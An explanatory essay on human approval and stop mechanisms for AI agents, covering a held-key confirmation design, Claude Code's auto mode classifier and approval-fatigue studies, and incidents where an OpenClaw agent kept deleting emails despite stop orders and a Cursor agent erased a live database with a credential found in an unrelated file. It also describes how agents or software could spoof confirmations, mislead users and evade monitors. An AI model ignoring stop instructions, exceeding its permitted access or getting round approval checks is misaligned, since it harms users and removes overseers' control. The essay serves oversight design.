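A small open-source project requires a person to be present only at the most dangerous moment. Its design note, *ADR-021*, concerns a command that permanently erases everything in a database. Someone might ask an agent to "clean up the database", and the agent, trying to help, might run that command. A password would not prevent this if the agent already has access to the password.

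The program therefore asks for a physical action first:

1. It warns that the deletion is permanent and asks the person to hold down the Enter key.
2. A bar fills up over three seconds, while the program checks every half second that the key is still down. Letting go early cancels the command.
3. Once the bar is full, the person releases Enter and presses the space bar.
4. The person types a password, and the program erases the data.

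If nobody presses anything for ten seconds, the program cancels the command. It then displays a request for any AI agent reading it to have a human run the command.

The space bar is there to stop a held key, which keeps sending keystrokes, from answering the next question by accident. The three-position switch on a robot similarly protects against accidental restarts.

*ADR-021* calls this a "live man switch" and presents it as the inverse of a dead man's switch. For three seconds, though, it works just like one, because letting go stops the process. The difference is that letting go of the keyboard does not stop the dangerous part, the deletion, once it has started, so the design is a strict way of approving one action.

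People completed the check in 5.2 seconds on average, with a 98 percent success rate, but the note omits the number of participants. In the one agent test it includes, the agent waited until the ten seconds ran out, and the data survived. This is encouraging for an agent that runs a dangerous command by mistake and stops when told to.

But the check cannot confirm that a person is holding down the key, because the program only receives signals that the key is down. The note acknowledges that software could imitate those signals or bypass the check, and describes the design as "intent friction," not as security. According to the note, an agent would need minutes or hours to get around the check, which would give a person time to notice. That is weak protection against today's programming agents, which can write a short program in seconds, and it doesn't help if nobody is watching.

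Even if a real person is holding the key, they may not have understood the request. An agent could mislead its user about what a command would do while asking them to run it and hold the key. The program's own warning reduces this risk if the user reads it.

According to the note, the check may be difficult for people with motor disabilities. Someone with a tremor, for example, might repeatedly release the key too early. Requiring a longer or stricter hold would exclude more people without making the check much harder for software to pass.

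Detecting imitation keystrokes would not solve this problem, because some disabled people use software that presses keys for them, and a program could easily mistake that software for an agent. Two other checks suggested in the note, measuring typing rhythm and asking people to pick out pictures of buses, would create new difficulties for people who type unusually or cannot see the screen. The note's other options are better: adjustable timing, spoken confirmation, approval on a second device, or a small hardware key that the person taps. A project that uses a held key should offer at least one of these from the start. Otherwise, some users will have to switch the check off or ask someone else to confirm for them.

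### Keeping the confirmation out of the agent's reach

An agent that controls a computer may be able to do almost anything its user can do on it. If the user confirms an action with a keystroke, a click or a typed "yes" on the same computer, the system may not be able to tell whether the confirmation came from the person or the agent. If it can't, the confirmation doesn't show that a person approved the action.

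Even a non-malicious agent may treat a confirmation request as an obstacle to finishing its task, like a cookie banner. An attacker who has taken control of the agent through a prompt injection would have an even stronger reason to get past the request.

The confirmation therefore has to come from somewhere the agent cannot act, such as a separate device. The agent must also be unable to change the program that checks the confirmation or the text that the person reads before deciding. A fingerprint is of little use if the agent can change the rule that requires one or describe a $900 purchase as a $90 one. The check also has to cover every way of taking the dangerous action, because a lock on one command does not protect a database that the agent can erase another way.

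ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, meets much of this description. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card before a dot pays. The user then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A dot works on a computer in the cloud, so it cannot complete the scan on the user's phone.

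According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the card details. An agent that skipped the check would therefore have no card number to type into a shop's website. But the wallet would not stop an agent from buying something through an account where the shop had already saved a card, so the agent would still have to recognize that the purchase needs confirmation.

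*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States on December 2. On the same day, dots became able to sign in to websites through a password manager, which gives them more accounts to work in.

Users may not always have to scan a finger for each purchase. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time. For example, a user might approve a weekly grocery budget once instead of scanning a finger for every order. That could be a sensible use of an expiring permission if the wallet itself enforced the budget and the end date. If the agent kept track of them, the user would again be relying on the agent to stop when it should.

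## Asking a person to approve each command in Claude Code

A shopper might approve a few payments a week, but a programmer working with an AI agent can get dozens or even hundreds of approval requests a day. Claude Code originally required its user's approval before running a command or changing a file. If the user did not answer, the action did not go ahead, so each request worked like a dead man's switch.

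Anthropic still lets users approve each command, in what is now called Manual mode, but in August 2026 it began making auto mode the default. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the commands. Anthropic made the change mainly because of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests fall into the habit of approving them without reading.

### How users loosened the rule

Users could see fewer approval requests by answering one with "don't ask again," writing a rule that allowed certain commands in advance, or starting Claude Code in bypass permissions mode, which skips almost all the checks.

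Many users let Claude Code run commands without approving each one, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. About 5 percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python. A rule allowing Python in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the approval prompts.

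Bypass mode lets Claude Code run commands without a person approving each one, much as a flagstick wedged against the pedal let a Tangara train run without the driver pressing it. The difference is that Anthropic built bypass mode and can count how often people use it.

Less checking sometimes leads to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a request that did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases of damage, so we can't tell from them how often agents work unsupervised without causing damage.

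### Approving commands and approving plans

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 percent reported in an earlier Anthropic article. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The 97 percent approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a careful user who objected only to danger would approve 99.9 percent. The lower approval rate for plans is stronger evidence, but carelessness is not the only possible explanation. A plan contains more to disagree with, such as a design the user would have done differently, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes.

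To find out whether people notice danger, someone had to show them a dangerous command and see what they did.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behavior.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

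The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more approval requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

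The table also suggests that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the testers and auto mode seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands.

### How much the experiment shows

Developers would probably do better on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The environment was also unfamiliar to them, which makes it harder to spot an unusual command.

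Other features of the study should have made the task easier. People often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look routine. To match auto mode, developers would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did. Familiarity with a project may help a lot, but it is unlikely to help that much.

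The fall from 17 to 5 percent is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic does not say how many testers received the dangerous command that late, or whether its position was random. Part of the fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, a decline over time fits older research on vigilance, including Mackworth's clock test.

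Even early in a session, though, testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, and fatigue that built up during the session cannot explain those misses. The testers may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands. Asking for approval less often would probably solve only part of the problem.

The experiment's published results also don't include how often auto mode blocked harmless commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Reassuringly, in Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by the company's employees.

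Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Willison (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He would like more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

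### What independent studies found

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

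These answers are more flattering than the result of Anthropic's experiment, as self-reports often are. But 77 percent also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, developers may pay more attention to a deletion request than their response to an ordinary request suggests. One interviewee described an easily noticed example, in which an agent asked to delete the computer's entire C drive.

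In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions.

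Much of the remainder came from 30 of the 34 letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would not mind. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68 percent.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 requests, each describing the action in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. A developer may see hundreds of technical commands before a dangerous one. At the rate Yan found, the confirmations in OpenAI's Operator would have prevented about 55 percent of mistakes, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 90 percent.

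### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a developer answers 200 requests a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The expected number of dangerous commands is

200 × 0.001 = 0.2 per day

or one every five working days. In a year of 250 working days, there would be 50. The number that get past the reviewer is

50 × (1 − d)

where d is the share the reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Dangerous commands that pass in a year | Average time between them |
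|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more requests | 5% | 47.5 | 5.3 working days |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 43.2 | 5.8 working days |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 41.5 | 6.0 working days |
| Auto mode, in an earlier test on real cases | 83% | 8.5 | 29 working days |
| Auto mode, in the experiment | 89% | 5.5 | 45 working days |

A developer who reviews like an average tester stops about seven of 50 dangerous commands a year and approves the rest. Spending even ten seconds on each request would take 33 minutes a day.

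The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. If dangerous commands were ten times rarer, every number in the third column would be ten times smaller, but auto mode would still let through about an eighth as many as the average tester. Many of these commands would do limited damage, for example because the developer had a backup.

### How auto mode replaces the person

Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional preview for teams, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's current instructions, *permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or organization has chosen otherwise. Organizations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

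In auto mode, an action usually goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It blocks anything the user has forbidden, and it ignores rules so broad that they would allow any program to run.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action.
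4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to get an action approved. It also does not receive the contents of web pages or files that Claude has read, where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

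If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. A dead man's switch also stops the machine when confirmation is missing, but here a computer supplies the confirmation, as with a heartbeat.

Some runs have no user to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, in the original design, repeated blocks ended such a run. Under the current instructions, Claude Code refuses the blocked action but lets the run continue. False alarms therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions has more chances to find one the classifier will allow.

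Users can still ask to approve particular decisions. If someone tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying a program, the classifier should block deployment until that person lifts the condition. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Where the classifier makes mistakes

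Before the experiment, Anthropic had tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history, even if that might make things tidier. The person who wrote the request would know whether they had meant to allow that.

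Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders what was flagged. The quick check alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. For someone whose agent takes 200 such actions a day, that is 17 false alarms, compared with fewer than one when the slower check is added. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for routine programming but less so for a hospital's database.

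*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear, but not how much Claude was allowed to change to achieve it. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. This was partly because its classifier never reviewed edits to project files, which made up 37 percent of all actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70 percent of the actions that it reviewed and should have blocked.

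Ji and colleagues note that their tasks were very different from Anthropic's, so the results do not contradict each other. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since then. But the findings of Ji and colleagues show that the 89 percent from the experiment applies to obvious dangers, and that the classifier can do much worse when it is hard to tell what the user wanted.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve commands themselves, so the gap may not be due to the reviewer.

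In a separate test of auto mode, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks bypassed.

### The case for human review

Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, such as live databases. Its engineers had earlier written that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

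Some of Anthropic's customers follow similar advice. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each command when Claude works on live cloud systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

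Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they do not show what most users do. But their exceptions make sense, because a mistake on a live system or in a message to a colleague is hard to undo, and the person often has information the classifier lacks, such as who else depends on a server.

The experiment is at most weak evidence against this kind of review, because it measured how people treat one request in a long series. It didn't test an engineer who has decided to check a single change to a live database. Careful review of a few important actions may succeed much more often than 13.6 percent of the time, though Anthropic has not published a test of it.

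*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers should make human review easier instead of treating its failures as inevitable. It suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI, so they keep the skill to judge the agent's work.

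Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did essentially this. A company could test its own staff by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous command and giving anyone who approves it a break or more training. The results would show whether its reviewers are closer to 14 percent or 90 percent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge performance.

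They also point out that careless approval can affect the agent. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model may learn to sound confident. This is a good reason not to treat a 97 percent approval rate as a sign of quality.

### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode became the default, experienced users of Claude Code already skipped manual approval more often than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

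Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

In effect, these users swapped a dead man's switch for a kill switch, which helps only if they are watching.

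Experienced users' higher interruption rate is some evidence that they are watching, but not that they are preventing harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction whoever is supervising.

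Claude sometimes stops to ask a question, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In February, Anthropic called this an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to do it. Auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask. This suits someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight, but it weakens a safeguard when the user is no longer approving commands.

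Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The experiment supports that view for long series of routine commands, but it is much weaker evidence against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions.

### Asking fewer and clearer questions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how asking less could be safer. In it, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse:

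r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

where r is the chance of catching a dangerous action and n is the number of requests so far. The chance never falls below 20 percent. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60 percent of dangerous actions by the 45th request and only 20 percent from the 65th onward.

When this reviewer had to approve all 125 test actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64 percent of actions were sent for approval, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review. The simulation also shows how an attacker could hide one harmful action among many harmless requests.

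Turan acknowledges that the simulation's result depends on the assumed pattern of fatigue. It assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command, but the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment was 17 percent. If people miss most dangerous commands from the start, reducing the number of requests will help less than the simulation suggests.

Yan's experiment gives another reason to doubt that fewer requests make people more careful. One group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40 percent in the group that had to approve everything. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect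 because some of this group joined after random assignment had ended.

**Approving a plan.** In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude normally studies the project and proposes changes but cannot edit the code until the user approves. The user makes one decision about the whole task, while changing direction is still easy. Users reject a high share of plans, which suggests that they think about these decisions.

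Approving a plan in advance cannot cover what an agent does when a step fails. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A plan to upload the report would have looked harmless. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks individual commands, blocked the attempt, so approving a plan works best alongside such a check.

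In Anthropic's study of agents built on its models, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied to a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day, asking the developer to approve only irreversible actions would produce one or two requests a day. Identifying these actions is difficult. AWS recommends using fixed rules to do it, because an AI model that has read an attacker's text might classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

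**Showing the effects.** A request is also easier to judge if it shows what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command may delete only temporary files in one project and the program's source code and history in another. Someone who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

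Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment without internet access and records what changes. An AI reviewer then compares those changes with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. In tasks that hid the harm inside a program the command called, harm still occurred in 7.8 percent of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks in which the program was harmless.

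This method cannot preview an email or a payment, because those take effect outside the isolated environment. For file changes, though, a person could read the same record. "This will delete your source code" is much easier to understand than `make clean`, and Anthropic's experiment would be worth repeating with requests written that way.

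## Two deletions by AI agents, and how fast a person can stop one

An approval rule protects a user only if the agent cannot act until the user approves. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an AI agent to wait for her go-ahead before changing anything in her email. The agent deleted hundreds of messages anyway, while she typed orders to stop. Two months later, another agent erased a company's live database and its backups with a single request.

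### Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message, on a Mac mini. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the emails reached that limit. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing the older parts with a summary that left out Yue's instruction to wait. OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, so the instruction was probably still on the Mac mini, but it was no longer in the text given to the model.

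Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m., she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one with a note about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

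OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Some or all of them may have been recoverable, because the notes in the screenshot refer to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail keeps them for 30 days. The email program the agent used, gog, needs an extra permission to delete messages permanently.

Yue called it a rookie mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she could have put the rule in a memory file, which survives compaction. Even then, the model could have failed to follow it. Evidently, no software outside the model checked for her approval before each deletion.

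### Why her stop messages failed

OpenClaw already had a kill switch. A message containing only "stop," "abort," "wait" or one of a few other words would have ended the run. But the software compared the whole message with its list of stop words, and none of Yue's messages matched. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* later added longer phrases to the list.

Her messages therefore reached the agent as ordinary chat. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which describes the current default, an ordinary message does not interrupt a running command. The model reads it only after the current batch of commands ends. If one of those commands loops through thousands of emails, the model may read the message too late to save any of them. The default may have been different in February.

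Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also stopped for "stop openclaw" and "do not do that." The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes "stop don't do anything," so any of Yue's three orders would end a run today. A stop button would still be much better, because someone in a panic might type a phrase that isn't on the list, such as "no, leave those alone."

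Even a recognized phrase may not stop processes the agent has started in the background. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end these, which is a poor arrangement because the user may be trying to stop an agent that isn't following instructions.

Yue's experience was fairly common among reported failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent incidents, looked at 42 failed interventions involving agents with relatively little autonomy. In 25 of them, the agent continued or escalated after the user's objection reached it. The study collected incidents, so it can't show how often agents ignore people overall.

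### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how a programming agent deleted the company's database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system for testing. The deletion went like this:

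1. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
2. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume.
4. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database as well as its backups.

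Crane writes that this took nine seconds, but does not say exactly which steps the nine seconds cover.

The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Like Yue's instruction, these rules were only text given to the model. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be right, but a model's explanation of its earlier behavior is weak evidence of what caused it.

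The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane places it one day after an announcement Railway made on April 23, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives April 24. Later dates in other accounts refer to later events, such as Crane publishing his post on April 25 and Railway telling him on April 27 that it had recovered the data.

On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Before the recovery, Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the records from those three months as permanently lost.

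Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS got all its data back. The lasting harm was therefore a few days of disruption and manual work. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but this figure may come from Crane's complaint that Railway still could not say after 30 hours whether it could recover the data.

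Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but it gave no such delay when a program sent the same request directly. Another customer had lost a volume through a direct request on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee said that the 48-hour window did not apply and the deletion was permanent.

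### How many actions follow a mistake

Suppose a supervisor is watching an agent and holding a dead man's switch when the agent takes its first wrong action. The number of further actions is about

r × (n + l + d)

where r is the number of actions the agent takes per second, n is the time the supervisor needs to notice the mistake, l is the time to let go and d is the stop delay. If an agent deletes five emails a second and the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice and one to let go, with a stop delay of one second, the agent deletes another

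5 × (10 + 1 + 1) = 60 emails

If the supervisor has left, the agent continues until the switch times out. The number of further actions is then at most

r × (T + d)

where T is the timeout. With a 30-second timeout and the same stop delay, this is

5 × (30 + 1) = 155 emails

This is the worst case, where the supervisor leaves just after confirming and the agent immediately makes a mistake. If the mistake comes at a random point in the countdown, the average is about 80.

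Shortening the timeout to ten seconds would reduce the maximum to 55 emails, but it wouldn't help when the supervisor is present and slow to notice the problem. A supervisor who never notices will keep confirming, so neither formula limits the damage in that case.

### Realistic times and speeds

Ten seconds is a reasonable guess for how long someone who is watching closely would take to stop an agent. In an experiment reported in *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. They took about five seconds on average for errors in the first step of its task and 15 for errors in the second. Individual times ranged from 2.4 to 19.6 seconds. Timing started when the robot began the faulty action, so these times include a period before anyone could have seen the error.

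People supervising software may take much longer, because a wrong command can look like a right one. Yue first asked what was happening and objected only about a minute later. Some people never notice the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, who were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight.

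Agents vary in speed far more than people do. In an example from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking took 5.8 seconds to produce one click. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code deleted files at about 466 a second. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's mishandling of junctions, which are links from one folder to another.

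The figure of five emails a second comes from Gmail's limits. Google allows each user of an application 6,000 units a minute, and moving one message to the trash uses 20 units, so the maximum is 300 messages a minute. According to Nylas, an email software company, these limits took effect for new applications in May 2026, so we can't infer from them how fast Yue's agent worked.

A program can also change the labels on up to 1,000 messages in one request, according to Google's *Method*, a reference page for developers. Removing the inbox label archives a message. Each request uses 50 units, so a program could make two requests and archive 2,000 messages every second.

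The table applies the two formulas to these speeds, with the same 12 seconds for an attentive supervisor and 31 for an absent one.

| What the agent does | Items per second | Attentive supervisor | Absent supervisor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through a website | 0.17 | 2 | 5 |
| Moves emails to the trash one at a time | 5 | 60 | 155 |
| Deletes files, as in the Claude Code case | 466 | 5,600 | 14,400 |
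| Archives emails in batches | 2,000 | 24,000 | 62,000 |

A dead man's switch is therefore quite effective for an agent that clicks through websites like a person, but if the agent runs commands, even an alert supervisor may release the switch too late to prevent most of the damage.

### How many actions one person can review

A person who approves every action avoids this problem, because the agent waits for each answer. But if each review takes 20 seconds, one person can review at most

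3,600 / 20 = 180 actions an hour

An agent that proposes one action a second proposes 3,600 an hour, so it would need 20 reviewers working without a break. For several agents, the number of reviewers needed is

a × r × q

where a is the number of agents, r is the number of actions each proposes per second and q is the number of seconds per review. Ten such agents would need 200 reviewers. If a company assigned only one, each agent could take 18 actions an hour.

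Reviewers also need some slack, because requests tend to arrive in clusters and some take longer than others. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times that average 20 seconds, requests wait an average of three minutes for a reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time. About one request in five waits more than five minutes, the limit after which Temporal's example program cancels the action.

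Many companies avoid the problem by keeping their agents on short tasks. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 systems in use found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At 20 seconds a step, a person can review ten steps in a little over three minutes, but a programming task with 300 steps would take 100 minutes, which the reviewer could spend doing some of the work themselves.

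Holding one switch for several agents saves effort but slows the supervisor down. Suppose someone checks ten agents in turn, for ten seconds each. If one goes wrong just after they look away, 90 seconds pass before they look at it again. At five actions a second, the agent can take

5 × (90 + 10 + 1 + 1) = 510

further actions, compared with 60 if it had the supervisor's full attention. Letting go of a shared switch also stops the nine agents that were working properly, which gives the supervisor a reason to hesitate. Separate switches avoid this, but the supervisor then has to find the right one.

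### What a dead man's switch would have changed

If OpenClaw had run only while Yue held a button on her phone, and letting go had also ended any command already running, she could have stopped the agent when she objected at 6:01. She was still typing at 6:03, so letting go would have stopped it about two minutes sooner, and she wouldn't have had to run to the Mac mini. If the agent was deleting one email a second, it deleted about 120 emails in those two minutes.

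A working kill switch would have saved as many emails as a dead man's switch, because Yue had already noticed the problem. She needed a way to stop the agent that worked whether or not the model followed her instructions. A dead man's switch would have helped more than a kill switch if she had been asleep, but it would also have prevented the agent from sorting her email overnight.

For PocketOS, letting go after the mistake would have achieved nothing, because the first wrong request did all the damage and the formula counts only what happens afterward. A supervisor would have had to let go before the agent sent that request. Even if all nine seconds had passed before the deletion, that would have been too short for the attentive supervisor in the example, who needs 12. The supervisor would also have had to see the danger in something that looks fairly ordinary, such as an agent searching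 files for a credential.

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes in which stopping the trading could have limited the firm's losses. A safeguard against a single irreversible action has to work before the action takes effect or make the action reversible.

### Approval before the action

Crane argues that destructive requests should require a confirmation the agent cannot supply, such as a reply to a text message. Railway would have to run this check itself. An approval prompt in Cursor might have caught this command, but an agent with a valid credential can often reach the same service another way.

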